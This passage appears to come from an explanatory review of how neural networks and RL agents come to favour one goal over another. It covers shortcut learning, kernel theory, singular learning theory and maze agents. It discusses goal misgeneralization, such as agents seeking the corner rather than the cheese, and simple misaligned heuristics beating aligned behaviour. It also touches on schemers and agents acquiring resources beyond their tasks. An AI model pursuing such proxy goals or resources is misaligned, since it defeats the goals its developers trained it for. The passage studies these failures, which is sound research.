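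Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always matched the label, a shortcut input ten times as large matched it 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier got every training example right. But on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

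The classifier had used the shortcut for most of the examples and memorized the noise in the rest, the exceptions. Memorizing takes only small weights when there are many noise inputs. If the classifier builds its noise weights from the exceptions' noise, the exceptions' scores rise in proportion to the number of noise inputs, while the effect on other examples grows only with its square root. Puli and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this solution has smaller weights than any solution that relies more on the reliable input. One condition is that the number of inputs must exceed the number of exceptions by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. If the dataset grows while the number of inputs and the share of exceptions stay fixed, this condition eventually fails and the theorem no longer applies. The number of exceptions could therefore matter as well as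 their share, which may be relevant to the CoinRun levels with displaced coins. However, the theorem concerns linear classifiers, and nobody has shown that CoinRun agents follow it.

Puli and colleagues suggest changing the bias. In their linear task, a classifier that gives every training example the same score relative to its label must rely only on the reliable input. Their losses fall until an example's score reaches a threshold and then rise, which pushes all the scores towards the same value. Across several vision and language tasks, these losses reduced reliance on shortcuts without shortcut labels. But they need training data that contain exceptions to the shortcut. When colour and shape agree perfectly, colour also gives every example the same score, so the new bias favours neither cue.

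### Extending by similarity

Kernel methods describe the same choice in terms of similarity. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input *x* from its similarity score *K* with every training input:

*f*(*x*) = α<sub>1</sub>*K*(*x*, *x*<sub>1</sub>) + α<sub>2</sub>*K*(*x*, *x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + α<sub>*P*</sub>*K*(*x*, *x*<sub>*P*</sub>).

Training sets the coefficients α so that the predictions match the *P* training labels, or nearly match them if there is a penalty on complicated functions. Each training example then affects the prediction for a new input in proportion to the similarity between the two inputs.

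The two-cue result follows from the simplest kernel, which multiplies matching inputs and adds the products. The training object (2, 1) has a similarity of 5 with itself and 3 with the test object (2, −1), so the prediction is 3/5 = 0.6. With a kernel whose similarity falls off with the squared distance *d*² as exp(−*d*²/2), the prediction is about 0.14. The test object is still closer to the good training object than to the bad one, but it is far enough from both that the model extends little of what it learned.

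Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the neural tangent kernel, which connects neural networks to kernel methods. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that very wide networks can fit their training data while their weights stay close to their random starting values. The output is then approximately linear in the small weight changes, and training is equivalent to kernel regression. To compute the similarity between two inputs, the kernel multiplies the output's sensitivity to each weight on one input by its sensitivity to the same weight on the other, then sums over all the weights. Two inputs are similar if a training step that raises the output for one also raises it for the other.

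For a network of this kind, we could calculate the whole prediction in advance by computing the kernel from the architecture, inserting the training data, and reading off the output for a screen with the coin in the middle. The calculation doesn't use the words "colour", "coin" or "right", so it would avoid the mistake of comparing human categories.

### What a kernel learns first, and what it never learns

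A kernel also determines the order in which a model learns. Given a training distribution, any kernel can be broken down into a list of basic functions φ<sub>ρ</sub>, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue η<sub>ρ</sub> that measures how strongly the kernel favours it. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, write the target function as a sum of these eigenfunctions with coefficients *a*<sub>ρ</sub>. The average prediction after *P* training examples is

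*f*(*x*) = Σ<sub>ρ</sub> [*P*η<sub>ρ</sub> / (*P*η<sub>ρ</sub> + κ)] *a*<sub>ρ</sub>φ<sub>ρ</sub>(*x*).

The fraction in brackets is the share of each component that the model has learned. The number κ depends on the penalty and on how much remains to be learned. The model learns components with large eigenvalues first and never learns a component whose eigenvalue is zero.

If colour and shape both have a scale of 1, "follow shape" is the sum of a shared part, the average of colour and shape, and a difference part, half of shape minus colour. If the cues always agree in training, the difference part has an eigenvalue of zero, and the model cannot learn it from more data of this kind. If colour is wrong in 2% of examples, the eigenvalues are 1.96 and 0.04, a ratio of 49 to 1. With a penalty that keeps κ above zero, the model has learned only half of the difference part by the time it has learned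 98% of the shared part. An object with the right shape and the wrong colour then scores 0.5 instead of 1.

This example shows how the learned function changes with the amount of data that distinguishes the two cues, which a theory of learned goals would have to predict, among other things. The same eigenvalues also determine training speed, so an unpenalized kernel model trained by gradient descent learns the difference part 49 times more slowly.

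Canatar and colleagues derived a formula for the average error when the test data come from a different distribution. The main addition is an overlap matrix, which records the sizes and correlations of the eigenfunctions on the test inputs. This matrix is the identity when the training and test distributions match, but when they differ, a component that was negligible in training can become important. In one of their linear examples, the target depended on 60 of 120 input directions, but the training data varied along only 30 or 40 of them. The error then leveled off, however many examples they added.

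A mismatch between training and test data can also help. Canatar and colleagues used the formula on 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s to find which weightings of the test images would give especially low or high error. The predictions closely matched the errors of kernel regression and of a neural network with layers of 2,000 units. The best training images they found resembled typical 8s and 9s, although the best choice for 30 examples could be worse for more.

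The experiments with real networks reweight images of the same digits, which is a much milder change than moving a coin. Canatar and colleagues also note that optimizing the training data requires knowing the exact test distribution, that the derivation uses a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, and that the theory applies to neural networks only while they behave like kernels.

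### When training changes the similarity

Useful networks usually leave the kernel regime. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* describes a network in that regime as a fixed feature extractor, because its internal representation hardly changes. In the feature-learning regime, the weights move far and the representation adapts to the data, so the scales *a* and *b* that determined the outcome of the two-cue problem also change during training.

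The size of a network's starting values can greatly change how it scores the test object, as a small example shows. Writing each weight in the two-cue model as the difference of two squares, *w* = *u*² − *v*², makes the model a tiny two-layer network. Every *u* and *v* starts at the same value, so the overall weights are zero, and the network is trained on the squared error in very small steps with cue scales of 2 and 1. The test object's final score is 0.60, as before, if the starting value is 1, but 0.87 if it is 0.1 and 0.99 if it is 0.01. All three networks compute the same function before training and fit the training data perfectly afterwards.

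This happens because the gradient for each *u* is proportional to *u*, so whatever has already grown grows faster. When the starting value is 1, the weights barely change and the kernel stays nearly fixed. When it is 0.1, the kernel's weight on colour relative to shape ends up nearly seven times what it was at the start. The calculation from fixed scales correctly predicts the winning cue here but badly underestimates its margin. Starting values can also act as scales. If the inputs have equal scales but colour's *u* and *v* start at twice the value of shape's, the score changes from a tie to 0.6 for colour.

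*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the limits of fixed-kernel theory and proposes studying networks as models with adaptive features. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that infinitely wide networks can still be kernel machines when they learn features, but with kernels that depend on the training data. It derives these kernels for Bayesian networks and for networks trained by gradient descent with a penalty on large weights. In both cases, the kernel has to be solved for together with the network's adapted representation. The resulting predictors have lower test loss on benchmark datasets than fixed kernels do.

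*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) extends this approach to fine-tuning, where a network trained on one task is trained further on another. Training on the second task starts with the kernels shaped by the first and can change them again. This is closer to how developers train modern models, in which the similarities between inputs come mostly from earlier training. These theories could in principle predict which of two cues a network will follow, but lower benchmark loss doesn't show that they do. A direct test would have to make the cues disagree.

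Vasudeva and colleagues studied how the optimizer affects the features that small networks use. In their data, one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters, at the upper right and lower right. Horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary also uses vertical position. They prove that, with unlimited data and fixed output weights, gradient descent aligns all the units of a two-layer network horizontally and gives a straight boundary, whereas Adam without momentum uses both directions and gives a bent one. In experiments on digits with a coloured patch, Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent when they reversed the link between patch and label.

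That advantage depends on the data. As described earlier, Muon, which also learns several features at once, did worse than gradient descent when a misleading pixel was faint. *To Use or not to Use Muon* explains this with a theory of deep linear networks. In these networks, gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first, and the time it takes to start learning each component is inversely proportional to that component's strength. A simplified version of Muon learns all of them at the same speed.

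The paper tests the consequences in a network with seven input sources and seven outputs, where each input source has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4. In training, each source appeared with only two of the outputs, so the network saw 14 of the 49 combinations. Stochastic gradient descent and the simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly. On the other 35, only the network trained by gradient descent gave the right answers, because it had learned a shared representation of the numbers. Gradient descent learned the more general rule here because of the same order of learning that made it concentrate on a bright misleading pixel in the other task.

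Predicting the behaviour of a network that learns features therefore requires calculating or measuring the similarities at the end of training. Brown and Young fit a similarity matrix to their maze agents, and some work on language models uses distances between internal activations. Neither approach derives the similarities from first principles, which was the appeal of the fixed-kernel calculation.

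### Reinforcement learning and the states an agent visits

All these results assume a fixed set of training examples, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own as it acts. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects which solution training favors when several do equally well in training, in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*.

In their setting, a system's state is a list of *D* numbers that changes according to a fixed linear rule at each step. The agent, or controller, chooses each action as a linear function of the state and is penalized by the state's squared distance from zero, summed over *H* steps. Actions themselves carry no penalty, so the best policy sends the state to zero in one move. Training uses only a few starting states. Infinitely many controllers act optimally from those states and differ arbitrarily on others, just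 as several goals can fit an agent's training and differ outside it.

Policy gradient starts with a controller that does nothing and improves it by gradient descent on this cost. Each step changes the controller's response only along directions of states that the controller visited. Razin and colleagues prove that the final controller still does nothing in any direction orthogonal to all those states. Its behavior outside the training distribution therefore depends on which states its earlier, worse versions visited.

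Two systems show the extremes. In one, the state stays where it is unless the controller acts. The agent never leaves the directions that it started in, and it does not extrapolate at all. In the other, the untrained system moves the state from position 1 to position 2 and so on, back round to position 1. Starting from a single state, the agent passes through every direction, and its error on unseen starting states, relative to that of a controller that does nothing there, is at most

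4(*D* − 1)² / (*H* + *D*)².

With *D* = 5, this is 0.64 for 5 steps and about 0.03 for 45 steps, and it approaches zero as episodes lengthen. Both controllers are perfect on their training states.

The minimum-norm rule would have given the wrong prediction here. Among the controllers that are perfect in training, the one with the smallest norm is the one that does nothing in unseen directions, and in the second system policy gradient doesn't converge to it. Razin and colleagues conclude that findings about implicit bias in supervised learning can't simply be carried over to control. They leave open whether policy gradient minimizes some other measure of complexity.

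Razin and colleagues prove that one step of training produces some extrapolation in randomly generated systems, but only for tiny learning rates. For *D* = *H* = 5, the learning rate has to be below about 4 trillionths. Their experiments show substantial extrapolation under much less restrictive conditions. They also trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum and to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target. An untrained controller lets both fall, so early training visits lower positions. The trained networks handled unseen starting positions below the training ones almost perfectly. To confirm that this wasn't inevitable, they deliberately trained other controllers that did well from the training positions but steered towards a different target when started from the unseen ones.

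Those other controllers are close to a case of goal misgeneralization, and ordinary policy gradient avoided them. But the theory covers systems whose equations are known, so the gradient can be calculated exactly, whereas the CoinRun agents learned from gradients estimated from sampled play. The kind of exploration also differs. An agent that wanders early in training sees many parts of a level, which may help it from unfamiliar starting points. But it can't move the coin, so wandering in levels with the coin at the right will never show it a level with the coin in the middle.

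## What does singular learning theory predict about competing goals?

Singular learning theory compares solutions by how freely a network's weights can vary around each one without raising the loss, whereas minimum-norm and kernel calculations compare cues by their scales. If two goals fit the data equally well, the theory predicts that an idealised learner will favour the one that leaves the weights more freedom to vary.

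### Why neural networks are singular

In most textbook statistical models, changing any parameter changes the predictions. For example, any change to the slope or intercept of a straight line gives a different line. Statisticians call such models regular. As data accumulate, the plausible parameters of a regular model form a bell-shaped cloud that shrinks towards a single point.

Different weights in a neural network can produce the same outputs. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, the weights 2 and 3 give the same outputs as 1 and 6, as does every other pair on the curve *ab* = 6. If the correct output is always zero, the solutions form two crossing lines, *a* = 0 and *b* = 0. At the crossing, we can change either weight without affecting the output, but not both at once. Geometers call such a point a singularity, and a model is singular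 if some changes to its parameters leave its predictions the same.

In the 2024 podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who works on applying the theory to neural networks, said it is interesting because different kinds of solution have different kinds of freedom. If every solution had the same freedom, the theory would not favour any of them. A network that ignores the coin might leave the weights that could detect coins free to take almost any value, whereas a network that seeks the coin has to keep those weights in place.

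Watanabe's theory measures this freedom with the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the solution's shrinks roughly like ε<sup>λ</sup> as ε gets smaller.

In the simplest case, the loss rises with the square of each of *d* weights. The settings within ε of the solution's loss then form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε<sup>*d*/2</sup>, so the LLC is *d*/2. In Murfet's example of a model with ten weights, the LLC is 5 if all ten affect the loss and 4 if two are free to vary without changing it. A weight can also be partly free. If the loss rises with *w*<sup>4</sup> instead of *w*<sup>2</sup>, the weight contributes ¼ instead of ½, because the loss stays low over a wider range. A solution with a lower LLC is simpler in that the data have to determine fewer weights, or determine them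 less precisely.

### Loss times *n* plus λ log *n*

The learner in this theory is Bayesian. It starts with a prior probability for every weight setting and multiplies it by how well that setting predicts the data. For a setting with average loss *L* on *n* samples, this factor is *e*<sup>−*nL*</sup>. To find the probability of a whole region, such as all the weights near one solution, we add up the prior times this factor over the region. The region's free energy is minus the logarithm of that total, so the most probable regions have the lowest free energy. Watanabe's formula for it, using natural logarithms, is

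*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is now the loss of the solution itself.

A rough argument shows where λ log *n* comes from. After *n* samples, a weight setting has lost nearly all its probability if its loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/*n*. The remaining settings fill a volume of about *n*<sup>−λ</sup>. The region's total probability, before normalization, is therefore about *e*<sup>−*nL*</sup> × *n*<sup>−λ</sup>, and taking minus the logarithm gives *nL* + λ log *n*. The full proof needs some technical conditions and leaves smaller terms, including one that depends on the prior and doesn't grow with *n*.

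Suppose a simple solution competes with a complex one. Subtracting their free energies gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution:

log odds = (λ<sub>complex</sub> − λ<sub>simple</sub>) log *n* − *n*(*L*<sub>simple</sub> − *L*<sub>complex</sub>).

The simple solution's advantage from its lower LLC grows in proportion to log *n*, while its disadvantage from higher loss grows in proportion to *n*. The more accurate solution is therefore favoured eventually, but this can take many samples. If the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001 and its LLC is lower by 5, the odds favour it until *n*/log *n* reaches 5/0.001 = 5,000, at about 54,500 samples.

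If both goals fit the training data equally well, as in CoinRun when the coin is always at the right, the loss term disappears and the odds in favour of the simpler goal are *n* to the power of the LLC gap. With a gap of 2 and 10,000 samples, the odds are 10<sup>8</sup> to 1. The table compares this with the case where the simpler solution has slightly higher loss.

| Samples | Odds for the simple solution if its loss is higher by 0.001 and its LLC lower by 5 | Odds for the simple solution if the losses are equal and its LLC is lower by 2 |
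| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 1 | 10<sup>6</sup> to 1 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 1 | 10<sup>8</sup> to 1 |
| 50,000 | 60 to 1 | 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> to 1 |
| 60,000 | 1 to 150 | 3.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> to 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 to 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> to 1 |

The figures for equal losses are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment, and they leave out the prior. An LLC gap of 2 can be thought of as four extra weights that have to take the right values. After 10,000 samples, each of the four has to be right to within about one part in 100, which makes the solution with the higher LLC less likely by a factor of 100<sup>4</sup>, or 10<sup>8</sup>. With more data, each weight has to be more precise, so this factor grows.

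More training data of the same kind therefore strengthens the preference for the simpler goal, even though both goals fit the data equally well. In Marty and colleagues' compression formula, by contrast, adding data doesn't change the simpler rule's advantage.

Data that distinguish the goals have a much larger effect. In the compression example, a rule that failed on 2% of examples required 0.14 extra bits per example, a loss gap of about 0.098 nats. An LLC advantage of 5 would outweigh that gap only up to about 290 examples. This number is also only illustrative, but it fits how much a few displaced coins changed the result in CoinRun.

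### Why a correct specification might not be enough

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same odds to a misaligned simple solution and an aligned complex one. Suppose that developers describe good conduct in a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications so well that aligned behaviour is the best solution to the training problem. A heuristic that complies on most training inputs may still need far fewer effective weights, because it can skip the edge cases and fine moral distinctions. With limited data, training could settle on the heuristic even though the specification contains no mistake. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot trades accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

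Unlike in the CoinRun case, the specification here separates the aligned behaviour from the heuristic on at least some inputs, so enough data would eventually favour the aligned solution. If the training data never separate them, more data doesn't help.

The argument also depends on the aligned solution having the higher LLC. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support this with general reasoning about how complicated human values are, not with a measurement, and they present the result as a proof of concept. Their best evidence that real training follows the formula comes from Carroll and colleagues, who trained small transformers to infer linear relationships from examples in the input. The networks first approached a solution that generalised and had a lower estimated LLC, then moved to one that memorised and had a higher estimated LLC. The formula predicts this order, but the simpler solution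 generalised, so a low LLC isn't a warning sign in itself.

### Cheese in the corner

The theory described so far concerns learning from fixed examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended it to reinforcement learning.

They replace the loss with regret, the difference between the average return of the best possible policy and that of the agent. A policy with average regret *G* over *n* episodes gets a factor of *e*<sup>−*nG*</sup>, following an idea from control theory that treats low-cost behaviour as probable. Episodes played by earlier versions of the agent still count towards the estimate for a later version, but with a weight that depends on how likely each version was to take those actions. With these changes they prove a formula of the same form,

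*F* ≈ *nG* + λ log *n*,

where *n* counts episodes. The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. That is true if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy. It would fail in a game where a lucky run can beat the best average.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory by training agents in a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner, an environment from the 2025 paper on minimax regret, which studies a training method meant to prevent goal misgeneralization. A mouse moves around an open 11-by-11 grid and earns a larger reward the sooner it reaches the cheese. The cheese appears in a random square in a share α of the episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly instead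 of estimating it. The agent was a neural network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm.

The theory predicts that training will pass through plateaus and that each sudden fall in regret will come with a rise in the LLC. Experiments matched both predictions. With α = 0.6 and a discount of 0.98, agents typically went through three policies, and the researchers estimated the LLC of each in 25 independent runs.

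| Policy | Behaviour | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation across runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up or left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| To the corner | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| To the cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

During training, the agents went through a long stage of following the proxy policy of going to the corner, although the cheese was in a random square in 60% of their episodes. Elliott and colleagues note that if one of their example runs had stopped after about 2,000 steps, the agent would have gone to the corner when its designer may have wanted it to seek cheese. They argue that an early policy can work in a fundamentally different way from later ones, rather than being a rougher version of them, as is commonly thought. It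 can persist because it is simpler, not because the optimizer is weak.

Whether agents went through the corner stage depended on α and the discount. The researchers trained 14 or 15 seeds for each of twelve combinations of the two. No agent went through the stage with a discount of 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7, and only some did with a discount of 0.98 and α of 0.7. A simple equation in α and the discount gives the time of the switch to the corner policy to within about 9%, but the researchers fitted its coefficients to these runs rather than deriving them from the free energy formula.

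So the experiment confirms the direction of the changes but doesn't test whether the formula gives the right number of episodes before a switch. The researchers also chose the settings for the LLC estimates because those settings had the most runs with two transitions.

The LLC estimates also need careful interpretation. To estimate an LLC, the researchers randomly vary the weights near their trained values, measure how much the average regret rises, and multiply the rise by a fixed number, set at 1,000. An LLC of 329 therefore corresponds to a rise in regret of about 0.33, which is large because no episode can earn more than 1. The varied weights gave much worse policies, so the estimate may depend on more than the immediate surroundings of the solution. The estimate also continued to fall gradually during the later part of the cheese-seeking phase, when the policy hardly changed. The same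 behaviour can therefore have different LLCs, depending on how the network implements it.

Elliott and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization is arguably an example of a simpler policy beating a better one. That describes the case with a loss gap, which exists whenever α is above zero because some episodes then reward only the cheese-seeker. The CoinRun case corresponds to α = 0, where both goals earn the same reward. For that case they cite the 2025 finding that agents learn to seek the corner, and they give no LLC for either goal in the main text. Their estimates of 126 and 329 don't apply there, because they come from measuring regret on episodes in which the cheese is mostly outside the corner. If the cheese were always in the corner, many of the weights that a cheese-seeker uses to find cheese in other squares would be free to vary. Its LLC would be lower, and the difference of about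 200 might shrink a great deal.

They also suggest, more speculatively, that a policy of acquiring resources could be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each task. An agent trained on many environments might then acquire resources even where a tailored policy would get more reward. They have not tested this.

### Is a low coefficient a simple function?

Joar Skalse, the first author of the work on which rewards fit the same policy, has argued that the theory doesn't explain generalization at all. His example is a model that learns polynomials:

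*f*(*x*) = θ<sub>1</sub>*x*<sup>4</sup> + θ<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>3</sub>*x*<sup>3</sup> + θ<sub>4</sub>θ<sub>5</sub>θ<sub>6</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + θ<sub>7</sub>θ<sub>8</sub>θ<sub>9</sub>θ<sub>10</sub>*x* + θ<sub>11</sub>θ<sub>12</sub>θ<sub>13</sub>θ<sub>14</sub>θ<sub>15</sub>.

The only data point is *x* = 1, *y* = 1. The functions 1, *x*, *x*<sup>2</sup>, *x*<sup>3</sup> and *x*<sup>4</sup> all fit, and most people would call the constant function the simplest. Skalse says *x*<sup>4</sup> has the lowest LLC. It requires only θ<sub>1</sub> to be 1, and the other weights can vary in many ways without changing the function. The constant function requires the product of five weights to stay at 1. A learner that favours a low LLC would then favour the more complicated function.

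This example doesn't quite work because all five functions have the same LLC. The square of a product of weights has an LLC of ½ near zero, the same as the square of a single weight. The five functions' LLC is therefore 5/2 if the loss covers a range of inputs, or ½ if it covers only *x* = 1. In the first case, *x*<sup>4</sup> has an advantage only in a smaller term that grows like log log *n*.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on how a model's weights encode its functions, and singular learning theory doesn't guarantee that a function with a low LLC is one that people find simple. For example, suppose a model has two weights, *f*(*x*) = φ*x*<sup>4</sup> + θ<sup>3</sup>, and is trained on a range of inputs. Near the function *x*<sup>4</sup>, θ is close to zero, so θ<sup>3</sup> hardly changes when θ does, and the loss rises only with θ<sup>6</sup>. The LLC is ½ + 1/6 = 2/3. Near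 the constant function 1, θ is close to 1, the loss rises quadratically with changes in either weight, and the LLC is 1. The constant function has the higher LLC, even though people would probably find it simpler than *x*<sup>4</sup>.

Murfet was unsure which of Skalse's polynomials had the lower LLC, but he accepted that a model with this property exists. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data points can generalize at all. But he agreed that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize well on the kinds of data people care about, and that some writing about the theory had given readers the impression that it already did.

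He also defended the theory's value. It connects a model's expected error to its LLC, so the question becomes why neural networks trained on natural data find solutions with low LLCs. Other defenders replied that the polynomial is an unnatural model. They argued that in a neural network, simpler functions usually leave more weights free, for example because two units can merge into one. Skalse thinks this is probably true, but objects that it's an assumption about neural networks that doesn't follow from the theory's mathematics. He would prefer to study the parameter-function map directly.

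Murfet similarly distinguishes the LLC from description length. He told Filan that the LLC behaves like description length when a solution depends on a definite number of weights in a regular way. In general, though, tolerance of errors also lowers the LLC, so a long set of instructions that still works after a small error can have a lower LLC than a short set that the error would ruin. An argument that schemers are likely because their goals have short descriptions therefore doesn't carry over to the LLC without further work, though Murfet thinks the concern itself may still be justified.

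### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

The formula describes the posterior, the distribution over weights that a Bayesian learner has after seeing the data. Real networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, and no theorem connects this process to the posterior in general. Elliott and colleagues leave this as an open problem. They match the number of samples in the formula to the number of training episodes so far, and treat the predictions as hypotheses to test.

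Skalse, although a critic of the theory, doesn't think the gap between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior is very serious. He relies on experiments like those of Mingard and colleagues, in which trained networks and randomly drawn networks labelled images in much the same way. Murfet considers the gap larger. He says that when training could lead to either of two nearby solutions, it's reasonable to expect gradient descent to favour the same one as the posterior, as it did in one small model he and his colleagues studied. If the solutions are far apart, he says, the outcome depends on the whole path through the space of weights, which is hard to translate into Bayesian terms. Nobody knows whether "get the coin" and "go right" are close together or far apart in this sense.

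The prior can also matter more than the formula suggests. It contributes a constant factor to the odds, which becomes negligible as *n* grows but was not negligible at the sample sizes in Murfet's small-model experiments. A factor of 10<sup>9</sup> in favour of the complex goal would outweigh the simpler goal's 10<sup>8</sup> to 1 advantage at 10,000 samples. Since a network's starting weights play a role similar to the prior, different initializations could lead to different outcomes even with the same LLCs.

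*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a different problem, which would remain even if training were perfectly Bayesian. The formula holds as the number of samples goes to infinity with the number of weights fixed. Modern networks have enormous numbers of weights, and in the worst case the number of samples needed could grow exponentially with the number of weights.

A single weight shows what can go wrong. A weight with loss *w*<sup>4</sup> has an LLC of ¼. Adding a tiny term, 0.001*w*<sup>2</sup>, raises the LLC to ½, because that term dominates close enough to zero. But it takes about a million samples to resolve that region, and with fewer the learner behaves as if the LLC were still ¼. The essay argues that this kind of blurring is typical. In the weight matrices of real networks, for example, the strengths of the components fade gradually, with no clean division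 between those that matter and those that are zero. In the essay's free energy calculation for matrices like these, the approximation based on exact singularities failed to give even the right rate of growth.

The essay still describes the LLC estimated at a realistic sample size as a useful physical quantity, something like a heat capacity, and credits the experiments that have used it. The relevant number for predicting goals is therefore the LLC estimated at the scale of actual training, which may differ from the one in the theorems.

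### From a coefficient to a goal

To predict what happens in CoinRun, we would need to know the LLCs of "get the coin" and "go right" before training starts. Mathematicians can calculate exact LLCs for only a few kinds of model, such as deep linear networks and some networks with a single hidden layer. For other models, researchers have to estimate the LLC from weights that implement the solution, and those weights usually come from training. These estimates aren't fully calibrated either. In 2024 Murfet said that they were accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million weights, but that for language models his group trusted changes in the LLC more than its absolute value.

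Researchers could partly avoid this problem in the cheese environment. They could train some agents on episodes that force them to seek the cheese, and others on episodes that reward only reaching the corner. They could then estimate the LLC of both using episodes with the cheese always in the corner. Elliott and colleagues' method allows a different α for the estimate than for training, although they apply it only when α is above zero. If the corner-seekers had the lower LLC, and agents trained only with the cheese in the corner went to the corner when it was elsewhere, that would be real evidence for the theory. But researchers would have to name both goals beforehand. They would also need a typical LLC for the cheese-seekers, which is hard to establish because estimates for the same policy vary so much between runs.

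Even an exact LLC would not be enough to predict how a network behaves off-distribution. The theorem relating the LLC to generalization concerns new data from the training distribution, on which the expected extra error is about λ/*n*. A weight also counts as free in the LLC if changing it doesn't affect the outputs in training, even if the change would completely alter the outputs elsewhere.

In the two-cue model with colour and shape, the LLC gives no reason to favour one solution over another. With scales of 2 and 1, any weights with 2*w*<sub>colour</sub> + *w*<sub>shape</sub> = 1 fit the training data perfectly. These solutions form a line, and the loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so every solution has an LLC of ½, whether it uses only colour, only shape or both. The prior therefore determines how likely each one is. If the prior for each weight is a normal distribution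 with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the object with the right colour and the wrong shape gets an average score of 0.6, the same as gradient descent from zero gives. But about 37% of the networks drawn from the posterior give it a negative score, which means they follow shape. Gradient descent started from random weights drawn from the same distribution produces exactly the same split, because training on these objects never changes the part of the weights that the data don't determine.

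## Has anyone predicted a learned goal from the training history?

In the two-cue calculations, the scales of the cues determined which one a model followed, but nobody can calculate those scales for a deep network. Brown and Young instead estimated something similar from behaviour. They trained 298 agents in simple mazes, measured each agent's preferences, and fitted a small model that predicts those preferences from the agent's training history.

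Earlier work had tried to predict the behaviour of a single finished network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. It used statistical analysis to look for which factors affected whether the agent went to the cheese or to the top-right corner. The analysis helps predict what an existing agent will do in a new maze, but it can be done only after training has settled the agent's goals.

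### 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects

In Brown and Young's basic task, each episode puts the agent in a new 8-by-8 maze with one object. The object is red, blue or black, and its shape is a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which gives 12 possible goals. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it, and the episode ends after 200 steps. If the object is always a red cross, seeking red things and seeking crosses earn the same reward.

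Every agent used the same kind of convolutional network, with 4.8 million weights, and learned by proximal policy optimization. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. They left blue out of the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so the results should mirror each other. This gave 12 single-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents. They trained another 190 agents on other sequences, adding a distractor, an extra object that doesn't affect the reward.

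Brown and Young put two objects in each test maze to find out what the agents had learned. The tests added the colour green, which no goal had used, and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

### Do the preferences fit together?

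An agent trained with one object at a time could behave erratically when it meets two. Brown and Young therefore checked whether its choices were consistent with a single ranking. They call an agent Boltzmann-rational if every object has a score *s* and the agent picks *A* over *B* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

For example, if an agent picks *A* over *B* 73% of the time, *A* scores 1 point above *B*. If it also picks *B* over *C* 73% of the time, then *A* scores 2 points above *C*, and the agent has to pick *A* over *C* about 88% of the time.

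They hid a quarter of the pairs, fitted scores to the agent's choices on the rest using the Elo method from chess, and used the scores to predict which object would win in each hidden pair. They repeated this for each quarter, and the predictions were right in 89.73% of cases, excluding near-ties. So 24 scores summarise an agent's choices on 276 pairs quite well, although nothing in its training required the choices to be consistent. But the scores come from watching that same agent choose, so this result shows only that there is a preference to predict.

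### Early goals persist and can block later ones

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how much an agent values that feature. On average, shape affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. The agent trained on a red cross fit the overall pattern and strongly preferred crosses to red things, but there were exceptions. The agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and valued diamonds only weakly.

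Agents kept goals from the first training stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The same pattern held on average across the two-stage agents, so the most recent goal alone poorly predicts what an agent will pursue.

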